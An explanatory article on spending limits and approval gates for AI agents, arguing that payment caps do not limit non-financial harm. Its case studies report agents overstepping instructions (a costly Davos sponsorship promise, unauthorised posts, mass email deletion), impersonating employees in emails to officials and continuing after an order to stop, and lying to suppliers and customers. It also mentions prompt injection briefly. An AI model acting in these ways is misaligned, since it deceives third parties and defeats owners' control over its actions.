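# Spending limits and non-financial harm by AI agents: tool classes, approval and unattended runs

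## What a spending limit on an AI agent does

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task step by step by calling tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. Its owner is the person or organisation it acts for. The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues consider a system more agentic if it has harder goals, works in more complex surroundings and needs less supervision. The tools matter most to anyone setting limits, because a language model on its own only produces text.

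A tool call is a request by the agent to a program that reads or changes something, such as a mail client or a payment service. The model writes the name of the tool and the details, such as a recipient or an amount. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, runs the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. Since the agent's calls pass through the harness, it is a convenient place for an approval gate, which holds a tool call until a person allows or refuses it.

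In LangChain, a programming library for building agents, an approval gate takes a few lines of code. In *Can your LangChain agent spend money without your permission?*, a post on the library's forum, DeboJolaosho asked how other developers managed agents that handle real money. One reply proposed a list that marks each tool as true or false. The payment tool and a paid online service were marked true, so a call to either would pause the run until a person responded. Web search was marked false and would run immediately.

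A spending limit caps the money an AI agent can pay out. Unwanted purchases were an early example of why an agent might need approval before it acts. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. One remedy they list is for the company that deploys the agent to block all actions without explicit approval. A cap of $100 per purchase would also have stopped the ticket, but the assistant could still have bought the cream cheese without asking.

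### From request to payment

The payments company Stripe runs a digital wallet for consumers called Link. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* introduced a version for agents in April 2026. Stripe's developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*, uses the purchase of a $35 book as its example.

The agent first inspects the checkout to see how the seller takes payment. It then creates a spend request, which contains the amount, the seller's name and web address, and an explanation of at least 100 characters of what the agent is buying and why. The customer reads that explanation on Link's website or in its app and approves or declines the request, while the agent checks for an answer every few seconds. If the customer doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the request expires and the agent has to create a new one. If the customer approves, Link returns a single-use payment credential, which is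 either a virtual card number for an ordinary card form or a digital token where the seller's checkout supports it. The agent uses the credential to complete the purchase and never receives the customer's real card number.

A checkout may show shipping or tax only after it receives the card details, so Stripe lets the agent submit a higher total, which the customer must approve again. If the seller tries to charge more than the approved amount, the agent must create a new request for the correct amount.

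Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in the United States on 8 September 2026, pays in this way. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an assistant that can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and that keeps working after the user closes the app. For every purchase the user approves the transaction total in the chat, according to Stripe. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse then pays with the method the user has saved there; elsewhere Link issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase. (Link's purchase protections, which cover some losses afterwards, are a separate matter from the limit.)

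The arrangement is already in wide use. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that shopping was the most common use of Muse six weeks after launch, with an average purchase of over $200, and that Meta had to work with Stripe in the first week to raise credit limits. Link's head of consumer product told Konrad (2026, *Data*) that Link powers about 200 agents. Daily spending through the agent wallet rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November, but from a low base, and Stripe has not published the sums (Inc. Russia, 2026).

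### Forms of spending control

Muse's users approve each purchase. Other arrangements allow some payments without approval, and most of them use one or more of the following controls.

| Form | Rule | A payment outside the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per purchase | No single payment above a set sum | The card issuer declines it |
| Total budget | Payments over a day, month or other period stay within a set sum | The card issuer declines it until the next period |
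| Single-use card | One card number for one purchase | A second charge fails |
| Permitted merchants | The card works only at certain sellers or kinds of seller | The card issuer declines it |
| Approval above a threshold | Smaller payments go through, larger ones wait | A person allows or refuses it |

A business can combine these on one card. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide for companies that give agents their own cards, limits spending to $100 per transaction and $1,000 per month in its sample code, and restricts an AI travel agent's card to airlines and hotels. Where two limits overlap, the stricter one applies, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*. A company that sets no limit still gets a default limit of $500 a day on each new card and a ceiling of $10,000 on each authorisation (the card issuer's approval of a charge before the money moves).

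The list of permitted merchants is usually a list of categories. Limits by individual merchant were still in private preview in Stripe's documentation, but a company can get the same effect by deciding each payment itself. Stripe sends the company's server the seller's name and the amount before the charge goes through, and the server can compare them with the order the agent is supposed to be filling. By default, the server has two seconds to answer before the card's standing rules apply. A person can hardly respond that quickly, so requiring a person's approval for payments above a threshold needs another mechanism. Stripe's *Issuing authorization rules* describes one in which a rule declines a payment above a certain amount, a text message asks the cardholder to confirm it, and the cardholder can try again after confirming.

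Total budgets are newer in consumer products. In April, Hill wrote that the person had to review every spend request in Link, with user-set limits planned for later. *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, still listed budgets without individual approval as a future feature on 19 October. Link's undated product page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, offers a choice between approving each purchase and approving a budget. The budget option may not be live on every account, so it is worth checking before relying on it. A prepaid balance is a simpler way to get a similar result. Stripe has begun letting selected users in the United States deposit money in advance for the shopping agent Instinct to spend, according to BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins*.

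Settings screens and price lists also use the word "budget" for the cost of running the model, which providers measure in tokens, pieces of text of roughly four characters each. Muse is free up to 100 million tokens a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* quotes Meta's chief AI officer as saying that the $20 and $100 monthly plans help to cover computing costs. A token cap doesn't limit purchases, since an agent can buy a $2,000 flight using very few tokens. Nor does a cap on purchases stop an agent stuck in a loop from using up its tokens. An owner therefore has to check which kind of budget a settings field controls. Here, a spending limit always means a limit on the money the agent pays out.

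### What the limit guarantees

A spending limit caps only the payments that go through the channel it controls, so a limit on one card doesn't cover other cards or wallets. Muse started with Link, and within weeks PayPal and Shopify's Shop Pay had announced that they would join it, as Asianet Newsable's *PayPal Joins Meta's Muse Checkout Ecosystem* reports. An owner who connects three wallets and sets a monthly limit of $500 in each has a total limit of $1,500 a month. Online services that charge by use are harder to cap, because the agent can run up a bill that reaches a card only at the end of the month, or that is sent as an invoice and never reaches a card.

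Spending can exceed the cap even on payments it covers. Stripe adds up spending on a best-effort basis, with a delay of up to 30 seconds, so an agent that makes several purchases in quick succession could overshoot a monthly limit. Tips and fees that a seller adds later can also take spending past the limit. A seller can also charge more than the authorised amount. In an example from Stripe, a seller authorised to charge $75 collects $92, and the company has to dispute the difference. These overruns are modest for most owners. Someone who needs a hard limit can set the cap a little below the amount they are prepared to lose to payments, or use a prepaid balance.

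A spending limit restricts only how much an agent spends. An agent can stay within a corporate card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes. A list of permitted merchants narrows that gap but does not close it, since an agent whose card works only at hotels can still book the wrong hotel.

### Why owners like it

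A spending limit is one number, and an owner can choose it without knowing anything about language models. It translates into a worst case more directly than most other settings on an agent. For example, a limit of $500 a month allows at most $6,000 a year, apart from the slack described above.

The limit also works outside the model. Agents read web pages and emails written by strangers, and some of these contain hidden instructions meant to take over the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Defences that try to detect such text sometimes miss it, so the Frontier Model Forum sees lasting value in fixed controls outside the agent's reasoning, which manipulated text cannot override. With a card limit, for example, a malicious page may get the model to attempt a $3,000 purchase, but the issuer will still decline it. This holds only while the agent has no means of changing the limit.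 Stripe lets some business accounts ask an agent to create new cards and cardholders, and an owner who gives that tool to the agent that does the shopping loses most of the limit's protection.

The third attraction of a spending limit, and the one that started the argument on the LangChain forum, is that it can cover new tools that nobody has added to the list of gated tools. A developer adds a tool for some unrelated reason, nobody updates the list, and the new tool runs without a gate. DeboJolaosho called this drift and proposed a global spending ceiling, which would act like a circuit breaker whichever tools were active. Others in the thread were less convinced. One preferred a stable set of tools, with a ceiling inside the payment tool if necessary. Another suggested starting the name of every critical tool with the same prefix, so that the gate would catch new ones automatically. Both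 suggestions depend on somebody remembering, when adding a tool, that it can cost money. A ceiling on the card doesn't, because it applies to any new tool that pays with the card.

On money, DeboJolaosho has the stronger argument in this exchange, though more clearly for a ceiling set at the card issuer than for the package the poster later published. As described on the forum, the agent calls a spend-checking tool before any paid operation. If the model has to make that call itself, it can skip it. The ceiling would be comparable to a circuit breaker only if the harness forced the check.

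### A small firm's assistant

Suppose a small firm has an AI assistant with eight tools. It can read mail, read the bank balance, search the web, write drafts, send email, post in the team chat, delete mail and pay by card. It may spend up to $200 per purchase and $500 a month without asking, but the owner must approve anything above either limit.

An order of printer toner for $180 goes through, but a $240 office chair waits for the owner's approval. If the month's purchases already come to $470, a $40 box of paper also waits, because it would bring the total to $510, over the monthly limit. These limits are plausible for office supplies, though a $200 cap would send the average Muse purchase to its owner for approval. If the firm puts a $200 limit on the card itself, the issuer will decline the chair even after the owner approves it, so approved purchases need a separate single-use card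 or a temporary increase in the card's limit. Both spending limits apply to only one of the assistant's eight tools. The other seven make no payments, so the assistant can use them any number of times without counting toward either limit.

Real firms work in much the same way, and some are stricter. Vlad Stan is the founder and only employee of Kubrio, a platform where children make films and games. Each morning his agent, Stash, reviews balances, subscriptions, failed payments and refunds and sends him a report, according to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* (2026). Stan also plans to let Stash pay contractors, with a human approving every payment.

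In an attended run, a person is present and can answer the agent's questions, as when the owner sits at the desk while the agent sorts the mail. In an unattended run, which is often scheduled, nobody is there to answer, as when the agent prepares a report overnight.

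## Why a spending limit does not limit loss

The small firm's limit of $500 a month caps what its assistant can pay by card. Most owners set such a limit because they want to cap all the losses the agent can cause. A payment cap does that only under two conditions, which can be stated with a little notation.

### The argument in symbols

Take all the actions an agent carries out in a month and call any one of them a. The argument uses four quantities.

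- B is the spending limit for the month.
- p(a) is the payment that the action sends through the channel the limit controls, such as the firm's card.
- v(a) is everything of value that the owner gives up or promises in the action, by any route. It includes p(a), but also store credit, loyalty points and promises to pay later.
- L(a) is the loss, meaning how much worse off the action leaves the owner and anyone else it harms. For a harmless action it is zero.

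The limit guarantees that the payments add up to no more than B:

Σ p(a) ≤ B

The owner would like the same guarantee for the losses, Σ L(a) ≤ B. It follows if two things are true of every action. All the value must pass through the controlled channel, so that v(a) = p(a), and the action must not lose more than the owner hands over, so that L(a) ≤ v(a). Then:

Σ L(a) ≤ Σ v(a) = Σ p(a) ≤ B

An ordinary card purchase comes close to meeting both conditions. If the assistant orders $180 of toner for the wrong printer, the firm loses at most the $180 and the time somebody spends on the return.

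Other purchases cause losses greater than their price. A legal alert on Mondaq describes a hypothetical agent that books a connecting flight exactly as its user specified, but with only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. Suppose the ticket costs $400, and the traveller misses the connection and pays $700 for another flight and $100 for a hotel. The loss is $800, twice the price of the ticket. If no purchase can cause a loss of more than k times its price, the total loss from purchases under a spending limit of B is at most kB. With k = 2, a limit of $500 allows a loss of $1,000. The limit is still useful, because halving B also halves the worst case.

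If an action makes no payment through the controlled channel, its loss cannot be capped at a multiple of that payment, since any multiple of zero is zero. An agent that pays with store credit hands over value that never reaches the card, so the value handed over, v(a), is greater than the payment, p(a). An agent that deletes the only copy of a contract hands over nothing, but the loss, L(a), is still greater than zero. The agent can take either action any number of times, whatever the spending limit B.

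Write F for the most that these payment-free actions could cost in a month, and W(B) for the worst total loss under a limit of B. Then:

F ≤ W(B) ≤ F + kB

When B is zero, W(B) equals F. Lowering the limit to zero therefore reduces the worst case by at most kB, leaves F unchanged, and stops the agent from buying anything. If the most damaging action is free, it does as much damage under a limit of zero as under a limit of $10,000.

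The table applies this to the firm's eight-tool assistant. The losses are invented, and each is the worst that one call might plausibly cause.

| Tool | Payment | Worst loss, limit of $500 a month | Worst loss, limit of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail, read the bank balance, search the web, write drafts | None | About $0 each, taken alone | About $0 each, taken alone |
| Send email | None | $20,000 (a client leaves) | $20,000 |
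| Post in the team chat | None | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Delete mail | None | $3,000 (the only record of an agreed price) | $3,000 |
| Pay by card | Up to $200 without asking | $200 | $0 |

If in one bad month the assistant makes each of the three costly mistakes that involve no spending once, and also wastes the whole $500, the firm loses $25,500. The worst single action accounts for $20,000 of that. With a limit of zero, the firm would still have lost $25,000, or 2% less, and the assistant could not have bought toner.

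The result depends only on how the figures rank by size. If the worst email this firm could send would cost it $50, the card would be the main danger and the limit would be the right control. An agent whose only tool is a card has an F of almost zero. An owner who adds a mail tool to that agent and still treats the card limit as the worst case can underestimate the possible loss.

The assistant can also spend the firm's money by email. If the firm has an account with a furniture supplier, the assistant can email an order for the $240 office chair without the approval that a card payment would need, and the supplier will invoice the firm.

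### Money that left by another route

In the clearest reported example, Annica Benning returned a swimsuit and asked her AI agent, Instinct, to show her alternatives from the same site. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, the agent sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming that she had bought a bikini. She couldn't cancel the order and hoped to return it.

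Benning's explanation is that the agent sends an approval link for anything it buys with a credit card, and this purchase used store credit. The story includes no account from Instinct, so the exact fault is uncertain. If she is right, the approval gate covered only credit card purchases, though she had assumed it covered all purchases. The value v(a) was the price of the bikini, and p(a) was zero.

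Gift cards, air miles and cards saved in a shop account create the same problem. Fonseka's *AI agents are coming, and one already tried to buy pavlova ingredients* describes how, in 2025, Amanda Williamson of Deloitte's AI institute in New Zealand asked an agent to order her a pavlova. The agent filled a cart with ingredients and tried to charge them to an old credit card of hers, but the order did not go through. An owner who sets a limit on a new card for the agent should therefore also remove the old cards from any shop account the agent can log in to.

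In Benning's second story, the agent made a booking that could have led to a debt later. She was travelling in New York and had Instinct handle her dinner reservations. It booked a table for an evening when she had other plans, which she says it knew about. The restaurant charged $50 a head for not turning up, so a table for four would have meant $200. Benning had the agent cancel and ask the restaurant to waive the fee, and she avoided it only because the restaurant agreed. A booking like this involves no payment, so a gate on payments would first apply when the restaurant tried to collect. If the card issuer declined the charge then, the diner would still owe the money.

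The largest sum comes from an agent that was sending text messages. One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an agent on the automation platform Tasklet to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent looked up people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it secured a slot but agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the agreement went against Heyneman's instructions. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which rounds the sum to $30,000, Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, says such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict.

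Heyneman did not pay the $31,000 because he did not have it, and the organisers responded by threatening to exclude him. Attending eventually cost him just under €4,000 (about $4,600), according to The Star. *An entrepreneur's 13 hours in Davos jail* (Hoffman, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had paid €1,800 for one roundtable, which may be included in the €4,000. He missed the roundtable because Swiss police had detained him over a home-made device he had left unattended, for which the agent was not to blame. Some or all of the money may be what attending would have cost him anyway, so the agent's promise cost him between nothing and $4,600. It also lost him some goodwill.

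It is also unclear whether the promise was legally binding. None of the three accounts mentions a signed contract or a lawsuit, and the only sanction they report is the threat to keep him out. More generally, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech that a principal is typically responsible for an agent acting within the remit it was given. The law firm Pinsent Masons pairs his remark with a comment that someone would first have to work out whether an AI system had exceeded its authority. The Star reports that this agent broke its instructions, so it might have exceeded its authority, but the businessman in Switzerland had no obvious way of knowing what those instructions were.

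A spending limit would have helped Heyneman a little by blocking a payment of 24,000 francs, much as his lack of funds did. It would not have stopped the agent from making a bad promise, which left him to choose between paying and breaking his word. Lee told CBS that shopping is not yet a good use for these agents and that he likes to control where his money goes. Heyneman's agent, however, committed him to a large payment during a conversation, not while shopping.

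### Getting the money back

Buyers can often undo a purchase. They can return the goods or ask for a refund, and if that fails, they can dispute the charge with the card issuer, which may take the money back from the seller (a chargeback). How well this works for an agent's mistakes depends heavily on how the agent paid. The table shows how this works in the United States, according to Mondaq.

| Payment | Rules | If the agent goes beyond its instructions |
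|---|---|---|
| A consumer's debit card or bank transfer | Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E | The payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials |
| A consumer's credit card | Truth in Lending Act, Regulation Z | The payment is arguably authorised, but the consumer can dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed |
| Commercial payment orders and all wire transfers | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith |

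US law caps a consumer's liability only for unauthorised payments, at $50 for a credit card and at $50 for a debit card if the consumer reports the problem within two business days. A person who hands over a card and a code has usually authorised any payments made with them, until they tell the bank otherwise. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which sells chargeback tools, traces this rule to the official interpretation of Regulation E. That interpretation concerns people such as relatives and co-workers.

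Lawyers disagree about how firmly the rule extends to software. Mondaq describes the legal position between a user and their bank as largely settled in the bank's favour. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) is more cautious and warns that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make". Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly take on the risk, because Regulation E also makes them responsible for certain errors. Chargeflow found no guidance from the regulator on AI agents as of November 2026. The law may yet change to favour the consumer, but an owner setting up an agent now should plan on bearing the loss.

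Private rules also make the customer responsible for an agent's actions. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any action by a company that provides agent payments, and add no new dispute procedure. The retailer Target already treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, PYMNTS reports. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks regard a purchase by an authorised agent as the customer's responsibility. He recommends giving the agent a dedicated account with a limited balance, which is sound advice about payments but is itself a spending limit.

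When a consumer wins a dispute over a credit card purchase, someone else still bears the loss, and Mondaq expects that in practice this will be the merchant. Disputes between users and the companies that provide the agents are the least settled, and depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

Two payments of the same size can lead to very different losses. PYMNTS gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The agent can accept a nonrefundable fare and add travel insurance without asking again. A refundable $600 ticket and a nonrefundable one use the same amount of the budget, but only the first is easy to undo. The potential loss also depends on the payment method. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the card networks voluntarily give cardholders more protection than federal law requires, and that newer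 systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency), may offer less. An agent told to find the lowest price might choose one of these systems because its fees are lower.

Britain and the European Union have not settled the question either. According to another Pinsent Masons analysis, a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorised any one payment, so it is hard to say which payments are unauthorised. The British government asked in July 2026 whether the rules on consent and liability need to change, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. By mid-November it had not published a response. In a survey reported in Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks*, respondents disagreed about who should be liable for a disputed £2,000 purchase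 by an agent. Of those asked, 24% said liability would depend on the circumstances, 21% wanted to share it and 18% would have charged the AI vendor.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act comes closer to addressing the problem in the Davos case. As Chargeflow describes it, consumers would choose whether their agent must confirm all contracts with them, some or none. Confirmation of a contract takes effect earlier than confirmation of a payment, and it could cover a purchase with store credit or a booking with a cancellation fee. The Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026, and it is not yet law. Because it would protect consumers, it might well not cover a founder negotiating a corporate sponsorship.

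American Express has gone furthest towards covering agents' mistakes. On 14 April 2026 it announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). The cardholder must confirm a record of what they want, which the agent sends to the company. If the purchase doesn't match that record, the cardholder first tries to return it and can then claim the full amount and other reasonable charges caused directly by the error. These terms appear in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, which still described the protection as forthcoming in May 2026. Kiplinger writes as if it were already available, so cardholders should check before relying on it.

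The protection would probably have done little in the three cases above. Store credit involves no charge to an American Express card. A no-show fee might qualify if it reached the card and the cardholder had confirmed what kind of booking they wanted. The Davos agent had made no card purchase. Purchase protection applies to card charges, so it mostly reduces losses that a spending limit already caps.

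Once people have read a message, nothing can reverse it the way a refund can reverse a purchase. Shane Mac, a startup founder, learned from an employee's screenshot that his agent had posted his bank balances in his company's Slack. He could delete the post, but his staff had already read it.

### Putting a price on harm

A defender of spending limits can accept all this and propose a better budget. The trouble so far comes from actions that cost the agent nothing, so the owner could give every action a price. Sending an email to a customer might use up $2 of the budget and deleting a message $5, even though no money moves. Call this price c(a) and make the total of the prices stay within B. If every price is at least as high as the loss, then:

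Σ L(a) ≤ Σ c(a) ≤ B

If emails and other non-financial actions count against the same budget as purchases, one number limits everything the agent can do. The owner can compare a risky email with a risky purchase on the same scale, and an agent that has used up its budget on messages has to stop.

The idea is reasonable, because businesses and courts put prices on harm all the time. The restaurant's $50 a head is an advance estimate of what an empty chair costs. Insurers make similar estimates for rarer events, and an owner can pay a known premium in place of an uncertain loss. Tearsheet's *Micro Case Study* describes American Express as underwriting agent error. A company representative told This Week in Fintech that the company would cover a mistake if the agent was registered and had shared the cardholder's intent beforehand.

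Pricing works well for harms that amount to a debt, and an owner can do it without an actuary. The budget has to count commitments when the agent makes them, with store credit counted at face value, a reservation at its cancellation fee and a promise at the full sum promised. Many public bodies already keep their accounts this way, setting money aside when they place an order. With a limit of $500, the bikini would have counted at its price and dinner for four at $200, while the Davos sponsorship would have exceeded the limit sixty times over. Store credit and reservations are easy to count because a shop's checkout or a booking form contains the price or the fee. Promises are harder because the harness would have to recognise that a text message in the middle of a long negotiation contained a promise to pay.

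Rare, large losses are a greater difficulty. Suppose the firm's assistant sends 400 emails a month, and one email in 10,000 causes the $20,000 loss in the table. The average loss is $2 per email, or $800 a month, which is within a monthly budget of $1,000. But one such email loses the firm twenty times that budget, and the chance of sending at least one within a year is about 38%. Pricing each email at the average loss keeps average losses within the budget over many years, but the inequality above requires each price to be at least as high as the actual loss. Pricing every email at $20,000 would meet that requirement, but the firm would then need a budget of $8 million a month for its ordinary correspondence, which makes the guarantee useless.

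Insurance is the usual answer to losses of this kind because it spreads them over many customers, but it works best when those losses are independent. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake in the same week, for example after an update. The law firm Freshfields (2026) sees a version of this problem in Britain, where payment companies must reimburse victims of certain scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving companies splitting the cost equally. If a similar rule covered agents, Freshfields warns, the companies' total exposure could be significant because agents can authorise payments so quickly and at such scale. Any such cover also has a maximum payout, and whoever suffered the loss bears the rest.

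Somebody also has to estimate the price before the agent acts. Few owners know whether one email in 10,000 goes badly wrong or one in 2,000. At the higher rate, the right price would be $10 per email, yet the firm would still have about a 9% chance of going a year without an incident. A single price per tool is also crude, because the same tool can send a lunch invitation or a client's medical history. A better estimate would depend on the contents and the recipient, and the model itself is the obvious candidate to make it. But a model that has misunderstood the situation will misjudge the price as well. Mac's agent confused chat groups with similar names, so if it had priced its post beforehand, it would presumably have priced it for the wrong group.

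American Express has good reason to price agent error accurately, and its terms show that only a narrow part of that error is insurable. It may refuse claims where the cardholder's intent was subjective or impossible to verify, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. Tearsheet illustrates the protection with a request for a "quiet hotel room under $250" that ends in a room beside a busy street. The $250 limit is easy to check, but "quiet" seems about as subjective as "really nice", so American Express might refuse a claim based on it.

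The defence is weakest on harm to other people, because the owner sets the budget and bases it on the owner's losses. When the restaurant waived Benning's fee, she lost nothing, and the restaurant bore the cost of any table it could not fill again. If the firm's assistant sends a client's private details to a stranger, the client bears most of the harm, and the firm pays only what a court orders or what it feels obliged to pay. An owner can add an amount for such harm to the price of each email. That would make the agent more careful, but the client never agreed to sell the information at that price, and compensating the client afterwards would not make it private again.

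## What agents have done without spending money

Non-financial harm is harm that doesn't come from a payment, even if it costs money later. During 2026, agents disclosed bank balances, wrote to officials under false names, gave advice that exposed company data, publicly attacked a volunteer programmer, deleted emails, and sent emails nobody had asked for. A spending limit would not have prevented any of this. Most of the agents were subject to some other rule at the time, and in some cases a person was watching.

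| What happened | Tool | Rule in force | Who was watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balances appeared in a company's Slack | Posting in Slack | Read-only access to the bank | Nobody, until an employee noticed |
| Officials received emails under employees' names | Email | A budget, and later an order to stop | The company's staff, after the first email |
| Advice exposed data inside Meta | Posting on a forum | Answers should go only to the person asking | An engineer expecting a private answer |
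| A blog post attacked a software maintainer | Publishing on a website | A short written code of conduct | The agent's operator, occasionally |
| An agent deleted over 200 emails | Deleting email | An instruction to wait for approval | The owner, on her phone |
| An email went out unasked | Email | The owner expected the agent to check with her | Unclear |

### Bank balances in a company Slack

Shane Mac used two agents on Grok Bot, an always-on assistant from SpaceXAI. One, which he named Personal CFO, could read his bank accounts but not move money. The other, Chief of Staff, had access to his company's Slack. Mint reports that he had used the assistant since August without trouble until Personal CFO posted in a team channel. The post showed his balances, the construction costs of a house project, and his regular payments for Netflix and car insurance.

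Read-only access worked as intended, since no money left the accounts, but it did not restrict where the agent could send what it had read. This kind of disclosure requires one tool that reads and another that sends, so an owner who checks each tool separately can easily miss the danger.

Mac blamed the error on an ambiguous instruction that the agent handled badly, and the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. Interpreting channel names more accurately makes the same mistake less likely, but giving Personal CFO no permission to post in the company's Slack would have been more reliable. Mac thought he had done roughly that. Requiring his approval for each post would also have worked if the request had shown him the channel name as well as the text.

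Another user in the Mint story, Shalini Dinesh, had a similar problem with names. She asked Muse to organise her son's 13th birthday party at a paintball venue, and the agent merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest. The mistake did no damage because Dinesh could check the guest list and correct it before relying on it, whereas the mistake by Mac's agent had reached his staff.

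### Emails under employees' names

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests agents by giving them businesses to run. In mid-April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. PBS's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) says the agent oversees almost everything except brewing and serving coffee. The starting budget was just over $21,000. Within weeks less than $5,000 remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona AI manager running Stockholm coffee shop*, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs.

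The agent also wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee. It said it did this because officials would respond faster to a human name. After staff told it to stop, it wrote under another employee's name. Andon Labs reported this in a post on 4 May, which PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* summarises.

Two ordinary faults could explain the repetition. Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) describes the agent working in cycles of roughly 30 minutes, in which it reviews its tasks and answers email before going dormant. The order to stop may not have carried over from one cycle to the next, or the agent may have treated it as a ban on using only that one colleague's name. In both cases, the order was only text for the model to interpret, and the mail tool did not enforce it.

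The emails cost Andon Labs no money, but the officials believed they were dealing with a person who had not written to them, and two employees' names appeared on letters to a public authority that neither had sent. A mail tool that always inserts the same sender name and a line identifying the agent would have prevented most of this. The agent could still have signed another name in the body of the message, so letters to authorities would also have needed a person's approval.

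The agent's spending mistakes were easier to see than an email sent under a false name, which doesn't appear in any accounts. The agent placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees, and it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. PYMNTS notes that such decisions showed up in the café's figures.

Some of the café's spending could also have fallen outside its budget. According to the Andon Labs post, as quoted on the forum Hacker News, the agent asked its baristas to pick up supplies on the way to work and pay with their personal credit cards, which a limit on the agent's own card doesn't cover. The agent also messaged staff at midnight. The Washington Times (2026) describes messages outside working hours as a breach of Swedish workplace norms.

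Other people who had not agreed to take part in the experiment also had to deal with the agent. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on how the agent applied to the police for outdoor seating. The agent enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. The police website didn't require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity system. If it had, the application would presumably have had to wait until a person signed in, but an agent's owner can't control which authorities check identity.

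Willison considers such experiments unethical because they take up people's time, and he argues that a human should review outgoing actions that affect others. Some commenters on Hacker News disagreed, pointing out that human customers also make mistakes and that a supplier can charge extra for an emergency change or drop a difficult client. This is a fair reply for suppliers, but not for the police or a licensing office, which have to deal with whoever contacts them and can't charge for the trouble.

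In an earlier Andon Labs test with a vending machine business, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude promised customers refunds that it never paid. It also lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms, according to The Star's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). The unpaid refunds saved the business money, so a spending limit could hardly have caught them.

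### Bad advice at Meta

On 18 March 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its internal agents had caused a security incident. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script*, which draws on reporting by The Information and TechCrunch, the incident began when an engineer asked the agent to analyse a routine technical question on an internal forum. The agent should have replied privately, but it posted its answer on the forum without asking. For about two hours afterwards, engineers could see proprietary code, business strategies and user-related data that they were not authorised to view.

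In the more specific account of the exposure, an employee followed the agent's advice and so widened access to the data. This is easier to believe than ComplexDiscovery's account, which attributes the exposure to the content of the post, because a forum post cannot change anyone's permissions. Meta has not published a detailed account that would confirm the more specific version.

Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. It said that nobody had mishandled user data and that it had found no sign of anyone exploiting the access. The known harm is therefore the time staff spent responding, and that some engineers may have read files they should not have seen.

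An approval gate on forum posts would have stopped the agent from publishing its answer. But it might not have prevented the data exposure, because the engineer could have approved a plausible answer, or someone could have received the same advice privately and followed it. A check on permission changes would have been more reliable. For example, a rule could require a second person to confirm any change that opens data to a large group, which would work equally well whether the bad advice came from an agent or any other source.

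ComplexDiscovery calls the incident a case of the "confused deputy", a term the computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced in 1988 for a trusted program tricked into misusing its authority. The term fits the forum post, since the agent had valid credentials and passed every identity check, but not the wider access if an employee made that change using their own permissions. The distinction matters because restricting an agent's permissions does not limit what people do on its advice.

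### A public attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to the library. The agent was built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools such as email, messaging and files. Shambaugh closed the proposal. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on.

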